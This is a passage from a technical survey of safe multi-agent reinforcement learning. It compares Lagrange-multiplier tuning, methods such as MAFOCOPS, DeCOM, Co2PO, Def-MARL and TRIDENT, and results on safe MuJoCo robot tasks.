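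| Fixed at 1, second set of runs | 1,985 | 2.4 | 1,905 | 1.2 |
| No penalty | 2,683 | 473.7 | 2,550 | 399.5 |

The standard multiplier again rose too slowly at the strict limit. A run has about 1,000 episodes, so the multiplier would have reached 1 only if the cost had exceeded the limit by an average of 25. Starting the multiplier at 1 brought the average cost within both limits without reducing reward, although one run in three still exceeded each limit. The larger step also met the strict limit, but it cut reward by 55% at the loose limit, which the team already met without it.

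The fixed-weight rows show how far to trust these comparisons. Training with a fixed weight ignores the limit, so the left and right halves of each row come from identical settings. Average reward still varied from 1,905 to 2,282, so smaller differences between rules mean little. The fixed weight of 1 was safe at both limits but more cautious than the looser limit required. An engineer also would not know in advance that 1 was suitable.

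### Fixed steps against Adam

Zheng and colleagues tested two ways of updating the multiplier in the versions of their method that penalize all agents equally. One changes the multiplier in proportion to the excess cost, using a fixed step size, and the other uses the Adam optimizer. In the table, "peak" means the running-maximum cost and "every step" means a cost at each violating step. Traffic figures are relative to training without a limit.

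| Task and cost | Measure | Fixed steps | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, peak | Time above the limit | 0.005 | 1.000 |
| | Completed trips | 0.786 | 1.002 |
| Traffic, every step | Time above the limit | 0.00004 | 0.985 |
| | Completed trips | 0.388 | 0.881 |
| Navigation, every step | Constraint satisfied | 90% | 12% |
| | Goal reached | 13% | 61% |
| Transport with one obstacle, peak | Constraint satisfied | 74% | 75% |
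| | Goal reached | 0.5% | 8.4% |

In traffic, Adam left the overload at or near its unconstrained level. In navigation, it made a cautious team reckless. The share of runs that reached the goal safely hardly changed, from 12% with fixed steps to 10% with Adam, so neither method solved the task. In transport, Adam helped a little.

A likely reason is that Adam discards the size of the violation. Suppose the cost exceeds the limit by 50 times the limit. If the excess is divided by the limit, an update with a fixed step size of 0.001 adds 0.05 to $\lambda$. Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 adds about 0.001, the same as for a tiny excess. A higher learning rate might have closed the gap, so the results don't rule out Adam in general. But an engineer who switches optimizers has to choose the learning rate again.

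### Why a limit of zero is hardest

When the constraint limit is zero, the multiplier can only rise. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the resulting instability gets worse as training continues. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* reports a similar problem in teams of agents.

When the cost limit is zero, there may also be no finite value at which the multiplier stops. Suppose that taking a risk with probability $p$ adds $\sqrt{p}$ to the reward and $p$ to the cost. The best policy at a given $\lambda$ maximizes $\sqrt{p} - \lambda p$, which gives $p = 1/(4\lambda^2)$. This probability is 1% at $\lambda = 5$ and 0.01% at $\lambda = 50$, but it isn't zero at any finite $\lambda$. Guarantees that the multiplier stays bounded usually assume Slater's condition, as *Lagrangian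 or Lyapunov?* does, and this condition cannot hold when the limit is zero.

A slow multiplier leaves the team unsafe for most of the run, and a fast one can stop the team from learning the task. Shmueli and Shperberg tested 12 StarCraft maps with a limit of zero casualties and found that only MAPPO-Lagrangian met the limit, which it did on one map after 2 million interactions.

A small positive limit lets the multiplier fall again, but slowly. With $d = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.001$, correcting an overshoot of 1 in $\lambda$ takes at least 10,000 updates. It is often more practical to stop updating $\lambda$ once the measured cost is acceptable, then check the policy on fresh episodes.

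### Reading the training curves

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost stays above the limit while $\lambda$ creeps upwards | Step too small or start too low | Start at a weight that worked in a short fixed-weight run |
| Cost stays above the limit while $\lambda$ is flat | $\lambda$ is at its cap, or the program resets it | Raise the cap and print $\lambda$ after every update |
| $\lambda$ rises in a straight line and cost does not respond | The policy update has no useful cost signal | Train with a large fixed $\lambda$; if cost still does not fall, check the cost critic |
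| Cost and $\lambda$ move in waves | Step too large, or a duality gap | Halve the step and see whether the swings in cost shrink |
| Reward and cost both stay low from the start | $\lambda$ too large before the team has learned the task | Lower the start or the proportional coefficient |
| Predicted cost meets the limit but measured cost does not | The update uses predictions | Update $\lambda$ from complete episodes |
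| Average cost meets the limit but one agent's cost does not | One multiplier covers several limits | Give that agent's limit its own multiplier |

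## Methods for larger teams and stricter constraints

Even a well-tuned multiplier leaves some problems unsolved. MACPO's updates are slow, a centralized critic needs more input as the team grows, a penalty grows only after violations, and individual runs can exceed a limit that applies only to the average. Newer methods address these problems one at a time, but they usually need a stronger assumption, more communication or another network to train.

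### Cheaper updates

Zhao and colleagues' MAFOCOPS, which trained faster than MACPO, splits each agent's update into two steps. It first computes the ideal new action probabilities, without requiring that a neural network be able to produce them. It then fits the agent's network to those probabilities with ordinary gradient steps.

The agents still update one after another, and each faces the same constrained problem as in MACPO, with a KL threshold $\delta$. If the policy could take any form, the solution would be

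$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{Z(s)} \exp\!\Big(\frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{\tau}\Big)$$

Here $A_R$ is the agent's reward advantage given the new policies of the agents before it, $A_C$ is its own cost advantage, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how far the ideal policy moves from the old one. The example below uses $\lambda = 1$.

| Action | $A_R$ | $A_C$ | Combined | Old probability | Ideal, $\tau = 2$ | Ideal, $\tau = 10$ |
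|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push hard | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Push gently | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Steer away | −4 | −5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Computing $Z(s)$ would require a sum over every possible action, which is impractical for continuous forces, but $Z(s)$ drops out of the gradient used to fit the network. This gradient makes actions with a positive combined advantage more likely and pulls the policy back towards the old one. Training skips any state where the policy has already moved further than $\delta$, and the agent's turn ends when the average KL divergence exceeds $\delta$.

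In theory, every update needs its own $\tau$ and $\lambda$, but Zhao and colleagues choose a fixed $\tau$ by trial and error and update $\lambda$ from measured costs with the standard rule, up to a cap. MAFOCOPS is therefore also a primal-dual method, and its multiplier must be handled as carefully as in any other.

Its bound on agent $i$'s cost after an update is

$$J_C^i(\bar\pi) \le c^i + \frac{2\gamma \max|A_C^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sum_{h=1}^{n} \delta^h$$

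This assumes that the agent starts within its limit, that $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are exact, and that $\delta^h$ bounds the KL divergence in every state. With MACPO's settings, the last term is too large to rule out any policy. The proof also has the same flaw as MACPO's when teammates affect an agent's cost.

Outside MuJoCo, Zhao and colleagues tested MAFOCOPS on simulated robot hands that several agents controlled together. MAPPO-Lagrangian reduced costs slowly. In an object-reorientation task, its cost then fell suddenly and its reward worsened. MAFOCOPS had a similar drop in cost but still reached an acceptable reward, while MACPO's reward was steadier but ended lower. These tasks have only one cost per agent, so the results don't show how the methods handle several limits at once.

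### Using only nearby agents

In a large network, most of the information that a centralized critic receives may be irrelevant to a given agent. A battery in one building hardly affects a building ten streets away. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea in Scalable MAPPO-Lagrangian. If a link joins every two agents that affect each other directly, an agent's κ-hop neighbourhood contains all the agents it can reach through at most κ links. Training works as follows:

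1. Each agent bases its policy on states in its κ-hop neighbourhood.
2. It estimates advantages from the same neighbourhood and leaves out everyone else.
3. Its objective combines a trust region bound with a bound on the error from leaving out distant agents.
4. The agents update in sequence, so each can account for earlier changes.

The method assumes that influence shrinks with distance. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes the same kind of assumption for a related method and shows that restricting policies to κ-hop neighbourhoods changes the Lagrangian by an amount of order $\phi^\kappa$, where $\phi$ is between 0 and 1. At three hops, this factor is 0.125 if $\phi = 0.5$ and 0.73 if $\phi = 0.9$. With $\phi = 0.9$, it takes 22 hops for the factor to fall below 0.1.

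How much communication the method saves depends on the shape of the network. With 100 agents and κ = 3, an agent in a line needs data from at most 6 others, and an agent in a square grid from at most 24. If every agent directly affects every other, each needs data from all 99 others. The method therefore saves no communication for three robots that hold the same load. It also doesn't suit a limit on total electricity use, because a distant building adds as much to the total as a near one.

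Zhang and colleagues prove that the team's reward improves and the limits hold if the agents optimize κ-hop policies in sequence. In their main tests, on MuJoCo robots, the method approached MAPPO-Lagrangian's performance once κ reached 3. However, one of the tasks divides an Ant robot among four agents, and three hops reach everyone in any connected network of that size, so this result is little evidence that agents in a large team can ignore distant teammates.

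### Separating reward from cost

A multiplier combines reward and cost into one training signal for one policy. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *DeCOM*, instead give each agent two networks, one trained on reward and the other on cost. At every step, the agents do the following:

1. Each agent draws a base action from its own observation and sends it to its neighbours.
2. Its second network computes a correction from its observation, its own base action and its neighbours' base actions.
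3. The agent adds a scaled version of the correction to its base action and carries out the result.

Sharing base actions could prevent the overshoot that occurs when three robots each push a load hard enough to move it 30 cm alone. Once each robot has the others' base actions, it can cut its push to a third. The base actions are random and also act as a shared signal, so the team is not limited to product policies.

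Each round of training first changes the base actions to increase reward, then adjusts the corrections several times. Each adjustment reduces the squared excess of the cost furthest over its limit. For example, if two costs are over by 1 and 3, their losses are 1 and 9, so the adjustment reduces the second. The limits apply to costs averaged over the team, and the method needs no Lagrange multiplier.

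However, the corrections ignore reward, so if two corrections would both bring cost within its limit, this step does not favour the one that loses less reward. Yang and colleagues prove that the two-part policy can match the best policy for the original problem, and that the corrections approach the limits if the steps are small, the losses are exact and a solution exists. The proof assumes the base policies are fixed, so it does not cover the alternation between the two networks.

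The largest test simulated 500 ride-hailing vehicles in Chengdu, using about a million real orders. One constraint limited the mismatch between idle vehicles and orders, and the other limited unfairness in drivers' incomes.

| Method | Revenue | Mismatch (limit 90) | Unfairness (limit 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 18,945 | 100.3 | 74.6 |
| Lagrangian | 18,819 | 103.2 | 82.5 |
| DeCOM, corrections from own observation only | 19,005 | 97.3 | 70.4 |
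| DeCOM | 19,287 | 89.1 | 63.0 |

Yang and colleagues write that DeCOM met both limits, but its unfairness was 3 above the limit. Sharing base actions clearly helped, presumably because drivers could avoid places where others were already heading.

The Lagrangian baseline is too weak to support general conclusions about multipliers, because it had higher costs than training without any penalty. Its costs were also higher in a treasure-collecting game with three unsafe areas, where its training curves never settled. DeCOM met all three limits in that game, but so did the versions without communication, since an agent can avoid an unsafe area without knowing its teammates' plans. Meeting the limits lowered the average reward from 1.67 without constraints to −1.24 with DeCOM. In a third task, with cameras that turn to follow moving objects, no version met the cost limit of 20, and the lowest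 cost was 32.9.

### Warning teammates before a violation

DeCOM's agents communicate at every step, whether or not there is any danger. In Co2PO, by contrast, an agent sends a message only when it predicts a hazard. Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, add this communication to PPO with a Lagrange multiplier:

1. From its own observation, each agent predicts the probability that its cost will exceed 0.1 now or within the next eight steps.
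2. If this probability is above a threshold, the agent writes a message to a shared blackboard. It contains a summary of the agent's state, the predicted probability, an "intent" vector and a "yield" flag.
3. Each agent reads up to three messages from teammates whose states are most similar to its own.
4. It chooses an action based on its observation and these messages.

The predictor can learn from ordinary training runs because its predictions can be checked against the recorded costs. The intent vector and the yield flag are also network outputs, but no training label ties the flag to whether the agent gives way.

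The threshold adapts so that agents write about 5% of the time. If they write 25% of the time, the threshold rises by $0.05 \times (0.25 - 0.05) = 0.01$ per step, up to a maximum of 0.95. This keeps messages rare but also blocks less certain warnings when many agents are in danger.

The similarity measure may also pick the wrong teammates. It compares the directions of two state vectors and ignores their lengths. If the vectors held only positions, robots at (1, 1) and (10, 10) would count as identical, while robots at (1, 0) and (0, 1) would count as unrelated despite being much closer together. This matters only if more than three teammates have written messages.

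Patel and Truong tested Co2PO only on robots simulated in MuJoCo. On the speed-limit tasks, its average cost was within the limit of 25, but 29% to 45% of evaluation episodes exceeded that limit, compared with none for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Co2PO also had higher costs early in training, which they acknowledge may be unacceptable on some real systems.

Co2PO differs from MAPPO-Lagrangian in tuning as well as communication, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of communication. Co2PO's multiplier started at 0.1 with a step size of 0.0005. The baseline's started at 0.78 with a step size of 0.00001, a hundredth of the value that Gu and colleagues list. Removing the blackboard while keeping all other settings is a fairer test of the messages, and it lowered the best reward within the limit by about 7% on each of two speed-limit tasks. Making every agent write at every step also lowered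 this reward, so the choice of when to write seems to matter.

### Limits on probability and severity

*Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang, 2023) shows that the usual penalty enforces the limit only as an average over time, with early steps counting for more. This is true even when agents anticipate hazards. The paper's agents each pursue their own reward, but the argument also applies to cooperative teams because it concerns only the penalty.

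Suppose the constraint value is how many centimetres too close a load is to an obstacle, with negative values when there is clearance to spare. The value is −4 for 80% of the weighted time, 1 for 10% and 6 for 10%. The average is −2.5, so the usual constraint holds even though the load is too close for 20% of the weighted time.

Tabas and colleagues keep the primal-dual method but replace the quantity that it averages:

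| What the penalty measures | Average in the example | What a limit on it controls |
|---|---|---|
| The constraint value itself | −2.5 | The average value |
| 1 whenever the value is above 0, otherwise 0 | 0.2 | The share of time in violation |
| The amount by which the value exceeds 1 | 0.5 | The severity of the worst cases |

The last row uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst cases. For a threshold $\alpha$, a limit $\delta$ on the average excess above $\alpha$ guarantees that the worst fraction $1-\beta$ of the time has an average of at most

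$$\alpha + \frac{\delta}{1-\beta}$$

In the example, the bound for the worst 10% of the time is $1 + 0.5/0.1 = 6$, which is exact. A threshold of 0 would loosen it to 7. Tabas and colleagues choose $\alpha$ by training once with a threshold of 0 and measuring the value that the resulting policy exceeds 10% of the time.

A limit on the share of time in violation can still allow a violation in every run. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a single violation at step 50 takes up only about 0.6% of the weighted time, so a policy could have one such violation in every run and still meet a 1% limit. To limit the probability that a run contains a violation, an engineer can assign a cost of 1 to the first violation and 0 to any later ones, without discounting. The expected total cost then equals that probability, so a limit of 0.05 allows violations in at most 5% of runs. The cost critic needs to know whether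 a violation has already happened.

Tabas and colleagues tested their penalties on two simulated agents whose goals lay outside the jointly safe region. The agents learned a safe policy sooner with the probability-based penalty than with the usual one. In the CVaR test, the usual penalty made the agents more cautious than necessary and reduced their reward, so a limit on the average is not always looser than a limit on CVaR.

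They also calculate how much separate critics for reward and cost can help while $\lambda$ is changing. With one constraint, separate critics can reduce the mean squared prediction error by as much as the variance of $\lambda$ times the average squared constraint value.

### Limits that must hold in every state

Some limits, such as a minimum distance from people, allow no violations. A state can satisfy such a limit and still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a load is 10 cm from a wall and moving towards it at 20 cm per second, and the robots can slow it by at most 10 cm per second each second. It needs $20^2/(2 \times 10) = 20$ cm to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever the robots do. At 12 cm per second, the robots could stop it in 7.2 cm, before it reached the wall.

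*Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning With Convergence To Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) distinguishes the states that satisfy the constraint now from the feasible region, where the agents can keep satisfying it. A method that ignores this difference may perform poorly or violate the constraint more often.

At the equilibrium named in the title, no agent can do better by changing only its own policy while respecting the constraints. This is a weaker condition than being the best team policy. In the two-agent game, the team that got stuck after large MACPO steps was at such an equilibrium, although it earned only about half of what independent agents could.

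A barrier function is one way to keep agents inside a feasible region. It assigns each state a number $B(s)$ that is at most zero only in a safe region, and each action must satisfy

$$B(s') \le (1-\alpha)\,B(s)$$

for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $B = -10$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the next value may be at most −8, and the one after that at most −6.4 if the agents use all the room allowed. They can approach the boundary, but only by using up a fifth of the remaining margin at each step. The condition guarantees safety only if such an action is always available.

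Writing a barrier function by hand is difficult for a team with complicated dynamics. DGPPO, a method from 2025, learns the function and the policies together, using PPO for the policies. The function depends on an agent's current neighbours, so it can adapt as robots move in and out of range. A learned function can be wrong in states rarely visited during training, so it doesn't provide the guarantee of an exact one.

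*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* defines safety as zero violation and replaces the multiplier with a reward target $z$. Let $H(\pi)$ be the worst violation, which is zero or negative if the policy is safe. For a given target, its method, Def-MARL, trains the policy to minimize

$$\max\big(H(\pi),\ z - J_R(\pi)\big)$$

If the result is at most zero, the policy is safe and reaches the target. The team then looks for the highest target it can reach safely. In this example, a cautious policy earns a reward of 10 and stays 2 cm within the safety limit, a moderate one earns 18 and is exactly at the limit, and a bold one earns 30 but exceeds the limit by 5 cm.

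| Target $z$ | Cautious | Moderate | Bold | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2 | 0 | 5 | Cautious |
| 18 | 8 | 0 | 5 | Moderate |
| 25 | 15 | 7 | 5 | Bold, but unsafe |

The highest safe target is 18. One policy network can cover all the targets if it takes the target $z$ as an input. Each agent predicts the highest target that is safe for it, and the team uses the lowest prediction.

This formulation avoids using a multiplier, which can only rise when the limit is zero. It also has no duality gap, because the argument does not require the set of policies to be convex. With a target of 0.086 in the two-agent game, the best independent policy makes both terms zero. Gradient training could still miss that policy, and the safety of the chosen target depends on learned predictions of $H$. Def-MARL doesn't need a starting multiplier, to which MAPPO-Lagrangian was very sensitive, but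 its policy has to learn how to act under a range of targets.

### Lyapunov constraints

TRIDENT, the drone method by Meng and colleagues, applies a condition like the barrier inequality to expected future cost. Let $L(s)$ be the predicted total cost from state $s$, plus a small safety margin. The new policy should satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[L(s')] - d \le (1-\alpha)\,\big(L(s) - d\big)$$

If the prediction is 10 over the limit and $\alpha = 0.2$, the expected excess must fall to 8, then to 6.4, and so on. A function used this way to force progress towards a safe set is called a Lyapunov function.

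The practical update is closer to MACPO than this condition suggests. Each agent solves a trust region problem that has a linear limit on its predicted cost and does not include $\alpha$. The two methods differ mainly in the recovery step. TRIDENT stops optimizing reward as soon as any cost exceeds its limit and follows the summed gradients of the violated costs, whereas MACPO first searches for a step that returns the cost to its limit while still optimizing reward. TRIDENT's rule works with several constraints, but lowering one cost may still raise another.

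Meng and colleagues prove that the total excess over $K$ updates grows no faster than $\sqrt{K}$. If the total were $10\sqrt{K}$, the average excess would be 1 after 100 updates and 0.1 after 10,000. Safe updates cannot offset unsafe ones in this total, unlike in the bound for an ordinary multiplier. The bound still allows individual updates to be unsafe. It also requires Slater's condition, so it does not cover limits of zero on non-negative costs.

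In a simulated network of drones that process data for users on the ground, TRIDENT had fewer violations than the other methods at every team size. The table gives each method's total violation score.

| Drones | MACPO | Li and Azizan's method | TRIDENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 11.4 | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 24.7 | 26.4 | 5.9 |
| 32 | 58.3 | 61.7 | 12.4 |

MAPPO-Lagrangian scored 10.0 with four drones. As the team grew from 4 to 32 drones, the score per drone rose by 11% for TRIDENT and 24% for MACPO, so most of the difference between the two methods was already present with four drones.

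TRIDENT also uses known formulas for radio links and energy use, which the other methods lacked. These formulas account for little of the difference in safety, since removing them raised the score only from 1.4 to 1.8. Removing the recovery step raised it to 3.9. Meng and colleagues describe MACPO as keeping its old policy when no safe step exists, but Gu and colleagues' version has its own recovery step. If the baseline lacked that step, the comparison understates MACPO's performance.

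In a simulated road intersection, TRIDENT had no collisions during training, compared with 2.6 for MAPPO-Lagrangian, 2.1 for MACPO and 1.8 for Li and Azizan's method. A shield, a hand-designed filter that blocks unsafe actions, also prevented all collisions but earned a reward of 39.8, compared with 47.8 for TRIDENT. An engineer who can specify which actions are unsafe may still prefer a shield, because its protection does not depend on what the policy has learned.

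### When a plain multiplier is enough

A plain Lagrange multiplier is still a sensible choice when the constraint sets a positive limit on an average, training happens in a simulator, and the team is small enough for a centralized critic. An energy budget for ten warehouse robots meets these conditions. The engineer can focus on the multiplier's step size and starting value, which published comparisons often tune poorly for the Lagrangian baseline.

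If the average is the wrong thing to limit, changing the cost function is easier than changing the algorithm. Counting only the first violation in a run, or only the excess above a threshold, takes a few lines of code and doesn't change the multiplier update. These costs become rare as the team gets safer, so each update needs more runs to measure them accurately.

Communication is worth adding if agents violate constraints because they don't know each other's plans, provided the radio link is reliable enough to be part of the safety system. A team trained with DeCOM or Co2PO may behave unpredictably when messages are lost, so the engineer should test it with the link switched off.

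For a limit that must never be broken, Def-MARL or a learned barrier function is a better starting point than a Lagrange multiplier. Neither guarantees safety on real robots, because real physics differs from the simulator's, so the robots still need an independent emergency stop.

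## Results on the safe multi-agent MuJoCo tasks

MuJoCo is a physics simulator for robots, and researchers have tested most constrained multi-agent methods in it. Two families of safety tasks use the same robots and similar names, but one requires the robot to avoid obstacles and the other limits its speed. A cost of 5 means something different in each, so scores from the two families can't be compared.

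### Two families of tasks

A label such as "Ant 4×2" gives the robot, the number of agents and the number of joints each agent controls. The Ant has eight joints, so 4×2 means four agents with two joints each, and 2×4 means two agents with four. HalfCheetah's six joints can be split among two agents (2×3), three (3×2) or six (6×1). ManyAgent Ant is made of linked Ant bodies.

Gu and colleagues created the obstacle tasks in 2021 by adding obstacles to existing multi-agent tasks and keeping their rewards. The Ant walks along a zigzag corridor 10 m wide. It incurs a cost if it topples over or comes within 1.8 m of a wall, which leaves a safe strip 6.4 m wide. HalfCheetah also runs in a corridor, but touching the walls incurs no cost. Instead, it incurs a cost of 1 at every step on which it is within 9 m of one of the bombs that move along the corridor.

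The speed-limit tasks belong to a later benchmark, Safety-Gymnasium. The robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step where its speed exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 2.522 for Ant 2×4, 2.418 for Ant 4×2 and 3.227 for HalfCheetah 2×3.

| | Obstacle tasks | Speed-limit tasks |
|---|---|---|
| What causes cost | Walls, bombs, toppling over | Moving faster than the threshold |
| Usual limit | 0.2 (Ant), 1 (ManyAgent Ant), 5 (HalfCheetah) | 25 |
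| Total the limit applies to | Discounted | Undiscounted, over one episode |
| When reward and cost conflict | Near an obstacle | Whenever the robot could run faster |

An episode in either family lasts up to 1,000 steps. On the speed-limit tasks, a limit of 25 therefore allows the robot to go too fast for 2.5% of a full episode. The obstacle limits apply to discounted totals, so they are less strict than they look. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an Ant that first came too close to a wall after 620 steps and stayed there for the remaining 380 would still meet the limit of 0.2.

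Every agent receives the same cost in both task families, so these tasks provide no evidence about teams whose agents have different cost limits.

### What the 2021 experiments found

Gu and colleagues compared MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with three methods that ignore cost: MAPPO, its sequential version HAPPO, and IPPO, in which each agent trains its own PPO policy and critic. They used five random seeds and reported learning curves but no table of final scores.

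The two constrained methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, started from unsafe policies and soon brought cost close to zero on the Ant, HalfCheetah and ManyAgent Ant tasks, while the other three methods exceeded the cost limits by a wide margin. MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward than MACPO. It also earned more than MAPPO on the Ant tasks, even though MAPPO was not constrained to avoid the walls. No method earned more reward than HAPPO on any task.

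MAPPO-Lagrangian updates its agents in sequence, as HAPPO does, while MAPPO updates them all at once, so the comparison with MAPPO does not show that the cost limit helped the Ant to walk. HAPPO is the right baseline for measuring how the safety constraint affects reward, and both constrained methods got less reward than HAPPO.

The curves support the conclusion that, on these tasks, a penalty or a constrained step can keep the robot away from obstacles at some loss of reward. They are weaker evidence that the methods can meet a limit chosen by an engineer. A cost near zero satisfies any positive limit, so the curves would look equally good if the limit had no influence. The limit was 10 on an additional set of ManyAgent Ant tasks and 30 on a task in which two robot arms fit a peg into a hole. On the peg task, too, both methods ended with almost no cost.

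### Scores on the speed-limit tasks

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* reports results for MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on the speed-limit tasks, from reruns published in October 2026. Shmueli and Shperberg trained the SafePO library's versions of both methods for 10 million steps with the default settings. They compared them with their own method, CA-MAMBA, whose agents learn mostly in a learned simulator, and stopped its training after 1 million real steps. The limit was 25. Each entry is the average over three runs, or two for MACPO on HalfCheetah, followed by the standard deviation between runs.

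| Task | Method | Reward, 1M steps | Cost, 1M steps | Reward, 10M steps | Cost, 10M steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2×4 | MACPO | 268 ± 70 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 798 ± 109 | 10.5 ± 1.7 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 439 ± 46 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 1,580 ± 185 | 1.4 ± 0.3 |
| | CA-MAMBA | 1,836 ± 678 | 17.4 ± 15.1 | – | – |
| Ant 4×2 | MACPO | 374 ± 96 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 1,287 ± 148 | 23.6 ± 6.0 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 562 ± 52 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1,866 ± 42 | 0.1 ± 0.2 |
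| | CA-MAMBA | 1,574 ± 304 | 0.5 ± 0.8 | – | – |
| HalfCheetah 2×3 | MACPO | 207 ± 26 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1,374 ± 86 | 22.0 ± 4.2 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 791 ± 66 | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 1,141 ± 36 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| | CA-MAMBA | 2,527 ± 229 | 16.6 ± 2.0 | – | – |

After 10 million steps, every average cost is within the limit. On the two Ant tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian earned 98% and 45% more reward than MACPO at a lower cost, and these differences are several times larger than the variation between runs. This agrees with the 2021 curves, even though the source of cost is different.

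On HalfCheetah the order reverses, with MACPO earning 20% more. Two MACPO runs alone are too few to establish the reversal, but the same order appeared in separate runs under a stricter limit, so it is probably real.

The training budget affects reward as much as the method does. MAPPO-Lagrangian's reward more than tripled on both Ant tasks between 1 million and 10 million steps, so comparing one method at 1 million steps with another at 10 million mostly measures the difference in budget. At 1 million steps, CA-MAMBA's reward was 2.8 to 12 times that of the two older methods. At 10 million steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian exceeded CA-MAMBA's 1-million-step reward on Ant 4×2 but not on the other two tasks.

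Training efficiency should be compared in steps if each step runs on a real machine, but hours may matter more in a simulator. On HalfCheetah, 1 million steps took CA-MAMBA about 4.5 hours, MACPO 1.1 hours and MAPPO-Lagrangian 0.7 hours. MAPPO-Lagrangian could have completed more than 6 million steps in the time CA-MAMBA took to complete 1 million.

### Scores under tighter limits

Shmueli and Shperberg also trained the methods with limits of 0.2, 1 and 5. A limit of 0.2 on an undiscounted total allows one step above the threshold in every five episodes.

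| Task and limit | Method | Reward, 1M steps | Cost, 1M steps | Reward, 10M steps | Cost, 10M steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2×4, limit 0.2 | MACPO | 299 | 0.19 | 859 | 1.21 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 520 | 0.29 | 1,549 | 0.13 |
| Ant 4×2, limit 1 | MACPO | 315 | 0.60 | 1,098 | 3.36 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 552 | 0.92 | 1,723 | 0.43 |
| HalfCheetah 2×3, limit 5 | MACPO | 181 | 0.00 | 1,317 | 5.00 |
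| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 775 | 0.23 | 1,138 | 0.10 |

MAPPO-Lagrangian met all three cost limits after 10 million steps. MACPO met only the HalfCheetah limit, with an average cost exactly at the limit, and its cost on Ant 2×4 was six times the limit. CA-MAMBA exceeded both Ant limits after 1 million steps with each of the three multiplier rules that Shmueli and Shperberg tried. Its lowest average costs were 0.91 on Ant 2×4 and 2.40 on Ant 4×2, both with a PID controller.

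Comparing the two tables shows how strongly each method responds to its limit. When the limit on HalfCheetah fell from 25 to 5, MACPO's cost fell from 22.0 to 5.00. On the Ant tasks, its cost also dropped steeply but stayed above the limit. The limit clearly affects MACPO's training, as expected, since MACPO recalculates its step from the current slack.

MAPPO-Lagrangian's results changed little between the loose and strict limits. On HalfCheetah, its reward was 1,141 under the loose limit and 1,138 under the strict one, and its cost was close to zero under both. On Ant 4×2, the strict limit lowered reward by 8%, while average cost rose from 0.1 to 0.43. The only sign of a response to the strict limit was on Ant 2×4, where cost fell from 1.4 to 0.13.

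If the multiplier had been able to adjust freely, it would have dropped towards zero while the cost was 25 below the limit, and the robot would then have run faster. These results look more like training with a nearly fixed penalty, which the small multiplier steps in some versions of the method would explain. However, a robot that has not yet learned to run at the threshold speed would also stay below the cost limit, so the results do not prove this explanation. A plot of $\lambda$ during training would show whether the penalty was nearly fixed.

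The distinction matters to an engineer because, if the penalty happened to suit these robots, MAPPO-Lagrangian's success under tight limits may not carry over to a task with different rewards and costs.

### When low cost means little movement

After 1 million steps, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian had almost no cost on any speed-limit task. Shmueli and Shperberg attribute this to the robots not having learned to move quickly yet. A robot that barely moves stays under the speed limit whether or not the method has learned to be safe.

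In the standard HalfCheetah task, reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. If the safety version keeps that formula, a trivial policy that runs at the threshold speed of 3.227 for 1,000 steps would score about 3,200 before the penalty. MAPPO-Lagrangian's score of 1,141 suggests that its robot moves far below the permitted speed.

The standard Ant task also gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the robot stays upright. If the safety version keeps this bonus, an Ant that stands still for a whole episode scores about 1,000, and MACPO's 798 on Ant 2×4 after 10 million steps is worse than doing nothing. Comparisons like this should include the score of a motionless policy, which takes minutes to measure.

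Episode length can hide the same problem. If a fall ends the episode, an Ant that falls after 50 steps has little time to collect any cost. Reporting cost per step or episode lengths exposes this.

Staying below the cost limit may also reduce reward, by an amount that depends on the task. MACPO's scores at two limits give a rough idea of how much. On HalfCheetah, 17 more units of cost came with 57 more units of reward, but that gain is smaller than the variation between runs. On Ant 4×2, 20 more units of cost came with 189 more units of reward. On Ant 2×4, the runs with the looser limit earned slightly less reward.

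MACPO therefore seems to gain little from the slack, and the slack cannot explain why MAPPO-Lagrangian earned so much less reward than CA-MAMBA on HalfCheetah. CA-MAMBA earned its higher reward with a fixed weight of 1 and an average cost below 3, so high reward and very low cost are compatible on that robot.

The remaining possible explanations for MAPPO-Lagrangian's low reward are that its agents learn slowly or that its penalty is too heavy. Training with the same code and the penalty set to zero would distinguish between them. If the robot is still slow after 10 million steps, the penalty is not causing the low reward.

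### What an average hides

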